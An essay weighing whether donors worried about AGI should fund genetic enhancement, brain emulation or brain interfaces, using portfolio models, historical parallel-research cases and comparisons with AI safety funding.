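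Success with flies may also be weak evidence about mammals. Fly brains vary little between individuals, and their wiring determines much of what they do. Learning matters far more in the mammalian cortex. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. A fly model can reproduce a reflex while treating every neuron the same, but copying a mathematician requires the details that distinguish that person's brain from others.

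Research on the roundworm suggests that a wiring map isn't enough to emulate a brain. Biologists have had the worm's wiring since 1986, yet a leading model from 2024 covers 136 of its 300 neurons and one kind of movement. When researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded the others, signals often travelled differently from what they would expect from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Another team trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The worm may be an unusually difficult case, since most of its neurons don't fire the way a mammal's do, but it also has by far the fewest neurons to model.

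Emulating a mammal brings a further difficulty, because nobody expects to record a whole mouse brain at work any time soon. Microscopes can resolve single cells only in the top millimeter or so of a living mouse brain, because tissue scatters light, and electrodes sample a few thousand neurons at most. Researchers would instead have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry, using rules learned in smaller animals, and they don't have those rules yet. The best recent model of mouse visual cortex doesn't need such rules because it was trained on 900 minutes of recorded activity. It predicts how neurons will respond to new films, but it doesn't include their wiring, so it is a simulation and not an emulation.

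Mapping is the part of emulation that money most clearly speeds up. The cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* quotes a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and having people correct the tracing would cost a further $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron in total. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the cost per neuron fell by the same factor again, the total would be about $50 billion.

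The cost of correction may fall quickly because software now does much of the work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, for samples of about a cubic millimeter, the latest methods reduce the cost of correction to about that of imaging. If that held for a whole mouse, the total would be around half a billion dollars, and a philanthropist could pay for a good part of it. But the result would be a wiring diagram of a mouse, and the plan requires human emulation, which is "likely a few decades away", according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

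### What extra connections might do

Benson-Tilsen's *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022) explains how an implant might raise intelligence. About half of a human brain is white matter, the insulated fibres that carry signals over long distances, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's. These fibres take up space and use a lot of energy, so we probably would not have evolved so many unless long-range communication was important for thinking. Wires and optical cables are faster and less bulky than nerve fibres, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that they use roughly as much energy. An implant could therefore give the regions that do abstract thinking more connections than could have evolved within those limits. It might also shift capacity from abilities that our ancestors needed to those that people value today.

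The proposal relies on neurons to adapt to the new wires, but an electrode is a poor substitute for a synapse. Synapses carry regulating signals in both directions, and the brain may need that feedback to learn.

Brain interfaces are severely short of connections. The implant that Neuralink's first patient received in January 2024, and used to move a cursor, had 1,024 electrodes. Benson-Tilsen sets the minimum for useful extra wiring at a million, about a thousand times as many. That figure could easily be too low, since the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain contains roughly 200 million, and a million electrodes would add only half a percent to it.

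Growth so far gives little reason to expect a million connections soon. Electrical probes used in neuroscience research recorded a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and several thousand by 2025, about a tenfold increase in 17 years. At that pace, even starting from 10,000 connections, the hundredfold increase to a million would take another 34 years. A well-funded company might go faster, but it would also have to make electrodes that kill fewer neurons than they record.

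Researchers have used light instead of electrodes to record about a million neurons at once in the cortex of a mouse. They gave the cells a protein that glows when they are active and replaced part of the skull with glass. This method captures only about two images a second, which is too slow to catch individual signals, and it can't change the neurons' activity. An interface that improved thinking would need to do that too, for very many neurons, precisely and for years, in a person who had agreed to the genetic modification.

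Linking two people might take far fewer connections. Benson-Tilsen suggests that about a hundredth as many could provide some of the benefit, which would be within reach of the next generation of implants. Two people could share half-formed thoughts directly, without having to put them into words. *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy* is much more optimistic and calls thought-sharing the easiest way to amplify intelligence once the hardware exists. It gives a group of ten implanted people about a 30% chance of carrying out a "pivotal act", an action that decisively ends the danger from AGI. It also warns of psychosis and of people losing their sense of who they are.

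That 30% applies only if someone has solved the hardware, and even then it seems high. Groups of brilliant people who know each other well already communicate quickly, and they still find alignment very hard. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* makes the related point that the bottleneck is the speed of human thinking, not the bandwidth of communication. Benson-Tilsen himself doubts that linked people would be much better at philosophical problems, and recommends trying it mainly because it will soon be feasible.

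The commenter also rejects aligning AI by connecting it to people's brains. An AI that people don't trust should not have access to their neurons, and one that is trying to help can ask them what they want. Mind-reading between people might be a better use of brain interfaces. If American and Chinese leaders could check each other's intentions, they might reach an agreement about AI more easily. That would need an implant that could reliably detect deception in an unwilling or practised subject, which is much harder than moving a cursor.

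A donor drawn to interfaces could start by funding experiments that test whether extra wiring between two brain regions makes an animal better at problems it had found difficult. A positive result would be a reason to pay for the large devices. If neurons failed to use a few thousand extra connections, a million would look much less attractive. Companies that treat paralysis have no strong reason to run such tests, so the donor's money would not simply duplicate theirs. But the tests would only provide information, and they would use little of the budget of a donor who was thinking of giving everything to interfaces.

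Brain research might also help with alignment without making anyone smarter. IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, points out that developers mostly train AI to behave well by rewarding answers that people like, which shapes what a system does but may not change its internal goals. Human brains contain circuits that produce self-control and concern for others, and a detailed map of them could suggest better ways to design an AI's rewards. So far the largest maps of mammalian brain tissue come from the cortex and don't include these circuits, which lie deeper. The paper's argument supports spending on brain mapping, which emulation researchers need anyway, much more than spending on implants.

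### What AGI builders could take from emulation

The most serious objection to emulation, which worried Bostrom, is that AGI builders could use what researchers learn about the brain long before anyone emulates a person.

A brain has many kinds of cell, many regions, and processes that run on timescales from milliseconds to years, and some of these are much easier to study than others. Researchers will therefore be able to emulate parts of a brain long before they can emulate the whole. Some of those parts will be what makes brains so capable, and an AI company could combine them with its own methods without needing the rest. It would probably do this better than the neuroscientists, because finding uses for such ideas is its business. On this view, emulation research does harm for most of its course and becomes beneficial only near the end, when it yields a complete human mind. A project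 is much more likely to stop partway than to get that far.

Human values might well be among the last things that brain emulation copies, so researchers could learn to build an intelligent system well before they could give it those values. Benson-Tilsen notes that the deep structures most involved in values are more varied than the cortex, so modelling them accurately would take more work. The cortex repeats similar circuitry over a large area, so a good model of one patch might apply to many others.

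Supporters have suggested several ways to avoid the problem, but each either depends on unusual luck or gives up most of what makes emulation attractive. A project could keep its work secret until it succeeds, but it would need many specialists over many years, and people change jobs and talk. It could try to copy the brain mechanically without understanding it, but nobody can measure everything, so researchers would have to work out which details matter, and that is a form of understanding. It could also avoid studying the brain's rules of learning, but the result would be a forgetful approximation that is hardly worth having.

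The objection has little historical support, since AI companies have built very capable systems while borrowing only a little from recent neuroscience. People who fear spillover usually explain this by saying that brain science hasn't yet learned much worth borrowing. That is plausible, but it makes the fear hard to test. At least some investors think there is something to find, since the company Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million to search for the brain's core algorithm. Its existence shows that AI developers would want the results, but it also means that a small donor might add little to the danger.

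Steven Byrnes, who works on AI risk and brain-like AI, divides the brain into two systems in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). The cortex and some other regions run large learning algorithms, and the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, including the ones behind human social behaviour. Byrnes wants scientists to understand the drives first, so that anyone who later builds a brain-like AI knows how to give it something like compassion. He thinks neuroscience is proceeding in the opposite order, because researchers with a talent for algorithms nearly all prefer to study the cortex.

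Byrnes says a better wiring map would help correct this. A map of the cortex mostly records what a particular brain has learned, much as the numbers inside a trained AI model record its training, and gives only indirect information about the learning process. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits that few people have tried to trace, and a cheap map would reveal a great deal about them. Stored maps of human brains would also give emulation a head start. If scientists already had those maps when they worked out the brain's algorithms, emulation might arrive almost as soon as brain-like AGI, instead of many years later.

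Byrnes is cautious about that last hope because glands, glial cells and chemical signals outside the synapses might all matter, and turning a map into a mind could take years longer even once the algorithms are known. He supports Eon's mapping work but is pessimistic about its attempt to build an emulation from a map.

Byrnes's argument is persuasive about maps but much less reassuring about emulation as a whole. The largest missing piece of an emulation is the set of rules by which neurons change as they learn, and Byrnes would like that knowledge to come late. A donor who pays only for maps avoids most of the danger but leaves the main obstacle in place, and funding work on that obstacle means taking on the danger directly. Some critics of emulation research tentatively accept that mapping might be an exception.

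How much spillover matters also depends on how AGI comes about. If companies can reach it by extending their present methods, they don't need the brain's algorithms, and emulation research does little harm. It also does little good, because AGI will probably arrive first. If present methods stall and AGI requires new ideas, emulation has much more time to succeed, but the brain is an obvious place to look for those ideas. Spillover is therefore most dangerous when emulation has its best chance of succeeding, so a donor can't dismiss the danger on the grounds that today's AI draws little on neuroscience.

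Interfaces carry less of this risk. An implant adds to a brain that already works, so its designers don't need to reproduce thought in software, and the result can't grow far beyond what a human brain allows. AI researchers could still learn something from the recordings, but an electrode array that samples a few thousand neurons is unlikely to reveal how intelligence works.

### Why a harmful route is no hedge

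People who doubt that emulation will work sometimes favour giving it a little money anyway, in case the other routes fail. That makes sense if the donor can lose only the money given. But if emulation research brings AGI closer, it also leaves less time for everything else the donor supports.

Spending on emulation could make a genetic programme less valuable by helping AGI builders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the programme has a 50% chance of working, that there is a 20% chance the children grow up before AGI arrives, and that success would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points. The programme is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 40, or 4 points. If spending on emulation lowers the 20% to 18%, that value falls to 3.6 points. An emulation project with the same benefit would need a 1% chance of finishing before AGI just to make up the loss, and 1% is not obviously too pessimistic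 an estimate of its chance. The calculation also leaves out the harm that an earlier AGI would do to ordinary alignment research and to efforts at regulation.

Spillover from emulation research does the most damage if AGI would otherwise have been slow to arrive, because genetically enhanced children could then have had time to grow up. A hedge should help when the main investment is doing badly, but emulation would do its harm when genetic enhancement had its best chance of working. A brain interface that turns out to be useless wastes the money spent on it but doesn't shorten the time the children have to grow up.

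## The case for spreading money across all three routes

The simplest reason to fund all three routes is that nobody knows which will work, and one success might be enough. Suppose each route has a 20% chance and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. But this assumes that each route keeps its 20% chance on a third of the money. If a third of the money gave each route only a third of the chance, the total would be about 19%, slightly worse than putting everything on one route. The case for spreading therefore depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra dollar falls as a route gets more money.

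### The best split

Call the money that goes to a route *x*ᵢ and the route's chance of success *p*ᵢ. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one route works is

1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ)

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the routes. An extra dollar raises a route's chance of success by *p*ᵢ′, the slope of *p*ᵢ. Because the chances of failure multiply, what counts is the proportion by which that dollar shrinks the route's chance of failure, which is *p*ᵢ′/(1 − *p*ᵢ). If this ratio is higher for genetics than for interfaces, moving a dollar from interfaces to genetics helps. At the best split, the ratio is equal across all the routes that receive money.

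Suppose that *p*ᵢ = 1 − exp(−*k*ᵢ*x*ᵢ), where *k*ᵢ measures how productive money is on that route. Each extra million then acts like another independent try at the problem, removing the same fraction of whatever chance of failure remains. The ratio is *k*ᵢ however much the donor has already spent, so all the money should go to the route with the highest *k*.

Now suppose that *p*ᵢ = 1 − exp(−*k*ᵢ√*x*ᵢ), so a route needs four times the money to make twice the progress. The ratio becomes *k*ᵢ/(2√*x*ᵢ), which falls as spending rises. Setting it equal across routes makes each share proportional to *k*ᵢ². If the values of *k* are 3:2:1, the shares are 9:4:1, or about 64%, 29% and 7%.

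The table compares three ways of dividing the same budget, assuming the best route would have a 50% chance of success if it received all the money.

| Division of the budget | Chance of a success with *k*ᵢ*x*ᵢ | Chance of a success with *k*ᵢ√*x*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| All to the best route | 50% | 50% |
| 64%, 29% and 7% | 45% | 58% |
| A third to each | 37% | 55% |

If returns grow only with the square root of spending, even an equal split beats putting all the money into one route, and it comes close to the best split. A donor who believes in such returns therefore doesn't need precise estimates of *k*. But with constant proportional returns, the equal split loses 13 percentage points.

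The donor is equally uncertain about success in both columns, so uncertainty alone can't justify spreading the money. It can cause returns to diminish, though. Suppose two routes look equally good, and each has a 50% chance of being impossible at any price. A huge budget spent on one of them can't raise its chance of success above 50%, while the same budget divided between the two could approach 75%. But if the whole budget would buy only about a 10% chance of success on a route that turned out to be possible, the overall chance is about 5% whether or not the donor splits the money.

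Each of the three routes might be impossible in this way. Extra connections might not improve thought at all, and the genetic effects that geneticists sum might no longer be additive far beyond the natural range. So a government or a billionaire who could push one route close to its limit has a good reason to fund another, but someone giving $50,000 does not.

The formulas also assume that money does no harm, which is doubtful for emulation because the research could spill over into AI. They overstate the benefit of spreading money if the routes tend to fail together. But a second success might be worth having, because emulated and genetically enhanced researchers could do different things, and one group might arrive years before the other. That somewhat strengthens the case for spreading.

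### Aircraft, bombs and vaccines

Economists have studied parallel research since the 1950s, when the US Air Force had to decide how many competing designs to pay for. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks an example Richard Nelson published in 1961, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months, or poor, in which case it needs $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good.

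With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is only 36%, and the saving on later development exceeds the cost of the second prototype. Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out, building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. The last column includes the cost of delay, which Nelson assumed was $1 million a month for the Air Force.

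| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| Up to three in turn | $80 million | 66 months | $146 million |

Building one at a time is cheapest if the Air Force can wait. It is the best plan overall if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. People who expect AGI soon consider delay very harmful, so for them the example supports working on several routes at once.

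The rest of the comparison is less favourable. Every plan in Nelson's example ends with a working fighter, so parallel work only gets the Air Force its fighter sooner and at lower cost, whereas all three routes to enhancement could fail. The fighter prototypes are also cheap and informative. An earlier RAND study, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), recommended parallel work most clearly when the advance is large, nobody knows which option is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. The three routes meet the first two conditions, but the third is harder to meet because they have no close equivalent of a prototype. A good result with mouse embryos would be encouraging, but only a grown person can show that genetic enhancement produces a better thinker, and the equivalent test of emulation requires emulating nearly a whole human brain.

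Companies often apply Nelson's advice by trying many things cheaply and developing only a few. Scherer recounts that in 1934 DuPont made 81 related compounds in its search for what became nylon, and chose five of them for further experiments.

The most famous parallel project is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. By May 1942 its leaders were considering five ways to produce the bomb material, and they expected each to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the leaders, warned that discarding some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously", according to Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*. He was right to distrust the rankings, which Scherer notes changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites at the end of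 1941, but the leaders cancelled the centrifuge plant within a year. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries seeking enriched uranium.

Even this spread of bets nearly failed. In the spring of 1944, no method was enriching uranium well enough to supply a bomb. The project's leaders had included plutonium as a backup, but in July the scientists at Los Alamos concluded that the main bomb design would never work with it, which left them without a working design for plutonium.

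Two decisions rescued the Manhattan Project. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory in two weeks around implosion, a bomb design that a small group had been studying as a second priority. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, ordered a plant for thermal diffusion, a way of enriching uranium that the project had rejected at the start but the Navy had continued to study. Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, so the managers fed its output into the other enrichment plants. By April 1945 they were using three supposedly competing methods as consecutive steps in one process.

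Lenfle concludes that working on several approaches in parallel lets managers combine them, add new ones and move people between them, as well as choose a winner. The case is good evidence that experts can rank approaches badly and that a neglected one can turn out to be essential. But it is a single case, famous partly because it succeeded, and the project had nearly unlimited money. One organisation also controlled everything, whereas a donor can't transfer Neuralink's engineers to an embryology laboratory.

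The three routes are also harder to combine than the uranium methods, which all produced the same substance at different strengths, so one plant could start where another stopped. A half-finished emulation would not help a geneticist, although the brain maps made for it might help interface designers. In this respect the uranium plants resemble competing ways of solving one problem within genetics, such as giving a cell the right epigenetic state. Lenfle reports that RAND's researchers found little benefit beyond three or four parallel attempts, and a donor could fund that many within genetics alone.

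In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) modelled how many COVID-19 vaccine candidates a country should have backed in 2020 by paying for factories before the trials had finished. For a conventional type of vaccine already in final trials, they assumed a 90% chance that any vaccine would work, 80% for the general technology, 80% for the particular variety and 50% for the candidate itself. Multiplied together, these gave the candidate about a 29% chance of success. A bigger factory couldn't make a failed vaccine work, so returns on any one candidate diminished sharply and buyers had a strong reason to back several.

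The best number of candidates depended heavily on the buyer's wealth. It was 27 for the United States, 12 for Chile and about one, on average, for low-income countries, which did best to back only the candidates most likely to succeed. Quadrupling the price of factory capacity cut the best American portfolio from 27 candidates to 12. For the world as a whole, half of the ideal budget would have bought about four fifths of the benefit. Most donors to human enhancement resemble the poorest countries more than the United States, because their budgets are tiny relative to what the routes need.

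Several of the vaccines then succeeded, including some based on a technology new to approved vaccines. Ahuja and colleagues accept that diversification had not proved critical by early 2021, but add that nobody could have predicted this. That is a fair defence, because insurance can be worth buying even if it is never needed. They also consider that they may have underestimated the chance of success or how closely the candidates' outcomes were correlated. If specialists with decades of vaccine data could misjudge those quantities, guesses about brain emulation deserve much less trust.

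Governments in 2020 had two further advantages over a donor to human enhancement. They learned within months which vaccine candidates worked, and they were mostly paying to manufacture vaccines that scientists had already designed, while a donor to these routes would be paying for the discoveries. Ahuja and colleagues point out that it is harder to estimate the cost of research than the cost of a factory, and harder to judge which research to fund.

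### One donor and the whole field

The economist Steven Landsburg argues in *Giving your all* (1997) that nearly all donors should pick a single charity. He imagines someone who plans to give $100 to the aid agency CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If a stranger gave CARE $100 first, the donor wouldn't decide that CARE no longer needed help and skip to the American Cancer Society. The donor's own first $100 shouldn't make them switch either, since it leaves the problem CARE works on almost exactly as large as before.

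The mathematics is short. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the good that the next dollar does on each route, gifts of *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ do about

*u*₁*d*₁ + *u*₂*d*₂ + *u*₃*d*₃

as long as they are too small to change the *u*'s. The way to maximise this is to give everything to the route with the largest *u*. Doubt about the true values makes no difference, because the donor can use best guesses. An investor has a reason to spread money that a donor lacks, which is that losing a large part of one's savings is more than proportionally painful. A donor who cares about the recipients has no such reason to protect the success of each separate gift.

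*The one charity theorem*, a blog post that proves the same rule, describes two exceptions. One applies when a gift is large compared with the recipient. This matters for emulation, which fewer than 500 people work on directly. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, $10 million would employ 50 researchers for a year, equivalent to at least a tenth of the field. The second $10 million would probably do less good than the first, because the best people would already have jobs.

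The other exception is a known funding threshold. If an emulation laboratory and a genetics laboratory each need exactly $3 million more to open, a donor with $6 million should fund both, but a donor with $3 million should choose one, because splitting the money would open neither.

Landsburg's rule and the portfolio formulas are compatible, because the formulas describe how the whole field should divide its money and the rule applies to one donor deciding where to add to it. Suppose that returns follow the square root, *k* is in the ratio 3:2:1 for the strongest, middle and weakest routes, and the field has $140 million. The best division is then $90 million, $40 million and $10 million. If other people have instead given $50 million, $80 million and $10 million, the next dollar does most good on the strongest route until that route reaches $90 million. A new donor with up to $40 million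 should therefore give it all to that route, even though all three deserve funding.

How much money each route already receives therefore matters as much as its merits, and for brain interfaces that includes commercial money. Only the part of Neuralink's budget that brings strong amplification closer should count, and that is probably much less than all of it, since the company can succeed by treating paralysis.

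In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen supposes that all funders share the same, entirely correct belief about AGI. If each funds the first few items on the resulting list of priorities without checking what the others have already covered, projects that would help within ten years get too much money, while a project that would help in thirty years but not in ten gets nothing. This neglect reinforces itself, because people don't propose slow projects when they expect no money for them, and funders who see few good proposals conclude that there is little worth funding.

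This is a strong objection to ranking causes by importance, but it doesn't refute Landsburg's rule. Landsburg asks where the next dollar does the most good, and the answer changes as other people give. A donor who took Benson-Tilsen's warning seriously would look for the most neglected good project and might well give it everything. The warning also doesn't always favour genetics. Benson-Tilsen was defending slow projects, including human enhancement, against fast ones. If all donors to enhancement adopted his own ranking of the three routes, they could leave a good interface experiment unfunded in the way he describes.

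Donors can avoid this by telling each other what they fund. Suppose 14 equally rich donors accept the square-root example. Nine could back the strongest route, four the middle one and one the weakest, and the field would reach the ideal split without anyone dividing a gift. If they can't coordinate, each could choose a route at random with those odds, and the overall split would be roughly right. Small donors could also pool their money in a fund large enough to pay for research into the options and make several grants. Otherwise it is better for them to make one well-chosen gift than three token ones.

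### Early studies

A small grant to a weaker route can be worthwhile even if it has almost no chance of producing enhanced people, as long as what funders learn from it could change where they spend the larger sum.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor has $100 million and that spending it all on genetics would give a 30% chance of success. Spending it all on interfaces would give a 60% chance if extra wiring works well, which has a one in four chance of happening, and a 4% chance if it works badly. The average for interfaces is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 4%, or 18%, so without more information the donor should choose genetics.

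An experiment that reliably showed which case was true would change that. A quarter of the time the donor would switch to interfaces and have a 60% chance of success, and otherwise the donor would stay with genetics and have a 30% chance, for an average of 37.5%. If the experiment cost $5 million and so reduced the chance of success by a twentieth, the average would be about 35.6%, still well above 30%. The experiment is therefore worth funding even though the donor will probably reject interfaces afterward. If interfaces offered at most a 25% chance, the same experiment would be worth nothing to this donor, because no result would justify switching.

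Real experiments are less reliable. A disappointing result with extra wiring might only mean the electrodes were poor, and a good result in rats might not carry over to people. If the experiment gave the right answer 80% of the time in either case, the average after paying for it would be only 30.5%, barely better than funding genetics immediately.

If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it does, a two-year study that holds up everything else would also reduce the plan's value by about a tenth. The reliable experiment would still be worth running, at about 32%, but the unreliable one would leave the donor worse off, at about 27.5%. The donor can avoid most of the delay by starting work on genetics immediately and keeping enough money in reserve to switch.

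Scherer's calculations support a short period of learning. He calculated the most profitable number of experiments to schedule when each has a 1% chance of success. If all of them had to run in the first year, the best plan had 108 experiments and a 66% chance of at least one success. If half could run after the first year's results were known, the best plan had up to 174 experiments and an 83% chance, while the expected time rose from 1 year to 1.4. Adding a third or fourth stage brought little further profit. The calculations leave out what researchers learn from failures, which would strengthen the case for stages. However, Scherer assumed that benefits last for 25 years and that no deadline cuts them off, so a donor who fears AGI should put more into the first round than he would.

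For genetics, a useful early study would try to give heavily edited animal cells the right epigenetic marks and see whether healthy offspring result. For interfaces, a useful early study would be the test of extra wiring in animals. For emulation, researchers might try to tell from a preserved fly's brain what that fly had learned, which would show whether a scan captures the differences between individuals. A donor worried about spillover might refuse to fund the emulation study, since a good way of reading memories could also reveal how brains learn.

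Each of these studies tests an obstacle that could stop its route, but none would settle whether the route can produce strong amplification. A negative result is most useful if the donor has decided beforehand what would count as one. Otherwise, the donor can easily treat a failed study as a reason for another grant.

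## The case for funding none of the three

A donor who fears AGI could fund alignment research or AI policy, which might help within a few years, instead of any of the three routes. People who recommend this may think that the money does more good elsewhere, or that a safe AI could later do the same work far more cheaply, even if they don't think enhancement is impossible or wrong.

### What else the money could buy

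Spending on AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). The estimates for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, up from roughly $570 million for 2025, though these totals include some double counting.

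Good projects can also start fast. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The table shows roughly what $3 million would buy in each field. That amount is the middle of the range that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced for its enhancement round.

| Use of $3 million | What it pays for |
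|---|---|
| Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory | About a month of its new funding from Coefficient Giving |
| AI safety grants of the average size in SFF's 2026 main round | 5 or 6 grants |
| Small AI safety projects at $30,000 each | 100 projects |
| Genetic enhancement | 0.3% to 1.5% of what Benson-Tilsen guesses the whole effort would cost |
| Emulation | 1% of the cost of imaging one mouse brain |
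| Brain interfaces | 15 researchers for a year, at an assumed $200,000 each |

The AI safety grants would fund complete projects whose results could affect systems that companies are building now, while the enhancement grants would fund a small part of work that might help decades later. Even an attempt to give more biologists access to brain-mapping technology costs $19 million, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

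Small safety projects still go unfunded, too. Grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for its first $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but it funded only 33, with an average grant of about $30,000, according to Manifund. At that average, $3 million would have covered all 91.

Benson-Tilsen answers that enhancement is far more neglected. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he asks whether the reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation, or the third on speeding up enhancement. Reprogenetics is his word for technologies that let parents choose genes for their children. "Third" is too low if it covers all three routes, because emulation alone employs up to 500 people, about as many as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted in AI policy, governance and advocacy. But very few people work on the epigenetic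 problem with strong amplification in mind.

Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its work is staff time, not money, which gives some support to the case for funding none of the three. If it would have paid for a project anyway, another donor who pays first mostly saves it money. A small donor can avoid this by looking for projects that large funders overlook or can't support. Lobbying is a plausible example, because American law restricts how much of it charities can do.

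In the discussion under his 2026 post, Benson-Tilsen went further, saying that putting more resources into alignment research "basically doesn't help at the moment". He would much rather see the next dollar go to enhancement or to a global ban on AGI research. But he does not rank enhancement above the ban, so a donor could agree with him about alignment research and still give all the money to policy.

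His own guesses give a rough standard for comparison. If a $600 million genetics programme brought enhancement forward by ten years, and that cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, other safety work would have to cut the risk by the same amount for the same money to match it. The $600 million is about a third of what the field expects to receive this year. A donor who thinks another $600 million for alignment or policy would reduce the risk by more than a point should fund none of the three routes. Nobody has measured either figure, and reasonable people could disagree about both by a factor of ten.

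Preventing lead poisoning is also a much cheaper way to raise IQ. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited money, one commenter claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that campaigns against lead poisoning, raises IQ for less than a dollar per point. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would be fantastic if true, but that he wants many more extremely clever people. Removing lead only prevents the loss of ability that poisoning would have caused, so the gains stop once the lead is gone.

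### Leaving the work to a safe AI

Zucco's plan was to align AI first and let it develop enhancement afterwards. If developers make a safe superintelligence, it could do that work faster than people can and with less danger to the first enhanced children, so money spent on enhancement today would have achieved very little. If developers fail to make superintelligence safe, it takes over before enhanced people can help. In both cases, the donor's money would have been better spent on alignment.

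Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) examines the same reasoning about many other problems and accepts it for some, such as drug discovery. If AI will soon find candidate drugs much faster, extra work on finding them by hand only matters until that AI arrives.

Forethought, a research organisation, also describes cases in which waiting is a mistake. Some problems arrive before any AI that could solve them, and some opportunities close early. Other tasks, such as negotiating a treaty or training people, take years however capable the AI helping with them is.

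Raising a child also takes years, but that isn't enough to justify starting now. If a safe AI already exists, it hardly matters for AI risk whether enhanced children grow up ten years sooner or later. Supporters of enhancement have a stronger argument, which is that people must solve alignment before an aligned superintelligence can exist to help, and the human-first plan is meant to provide people able to do so.

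Benson-Tilsen rejects the advice to align AI first because it assumes that today's researchers can do it. He compares them to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in 15 years. He argues that people want an aligned AGI because they need more intelligence than they have, and that enhancing people is another way to get it.

The other half of the argument, that enhanced people will come too late, also has a gap. It assumes AGI will arrive before they grow up, but AGI might take longer, especially if governments agree on a pause.

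Enhancement can prevent a catastrophe only if present researchers would otherwise fail to solve alignment in time, so its value is proportional to 1 − *a*, where *a* is the chance that they would succeed without help. A donor who puts *a* at 50% should value enhancement half as much as one who puts it at zero, and a donor who puts it at 90%, a tenth as much. Moderate optimism about alignment is therefore a fairly weak reason to dismiss enhancement. How much another million dollars would raise *a* probably matters more. A donor could think alignment quite likely to fail and still believe that more money would improve its chances a lot, in which case alignment research might be the better use of the money.

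Enhanced people might also be useful if alignment turns out to be easy. Forethought warns that a small group could use AI to seize power before superintelligence exists, and that this may be irreversible. Wiser politicians and company leaders would help, but only if they already held those jobs when the danger came. Enhanced children would have to grow up and then build careers, which makes the timing even harder.

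### What AI speeds up

AI can help with enhancement long before it becomes superintelligent. *Biological superintelligence*, another post on the EA Forum, suggested that systems short of AGI might speed up science enough for enhanced or emulated minds to arrive first. A commenter replied that most people expect AGI to come before emulation or good brain interfaces.

Even if AI speeds up AGI research and genetic enhancement research equally, enhancement loses ground to AGI because children still take as long to grow up. In an invented example, enhancement needs 10 years of research and 20 years for the children to grow up, and AGI is 40 years away, so the enhanced adults arrive ten years before AGI. If AI doubles the speed of research in both fields, AGI takes 20 years and enhancement takes 25 (5 + 20), so the enhanced adults arrive five years after AGI. A method that works on adults and needed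 30 years of research would take 15 and still arrive before AGI, provided that AI doubled the speed of its experiments.

That proviso is doubtful. Forethought expects AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. AI research also needs expensive experiments, but they run on computers. Benson-Tilsen thinks the ideas that matter most for AGI will not come much faster, because writing code isn't the bottleneck. The head of AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving now expects powerful AI sooner than before, partly because of the rise of AI agents that write software.

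AI has helped most visibly with mapping brains, where people have to correct tracing software that sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two into one. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and Vivekananthan, 2025) tested general-purpose language models on this work, and the best still did worse than experts. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, June 2026) describes a specialised model trained on more than 716,000 expert decisions about mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains. It matched human accuracy at repairing splits and identifying merges, but it does less well on data unlike its training data.

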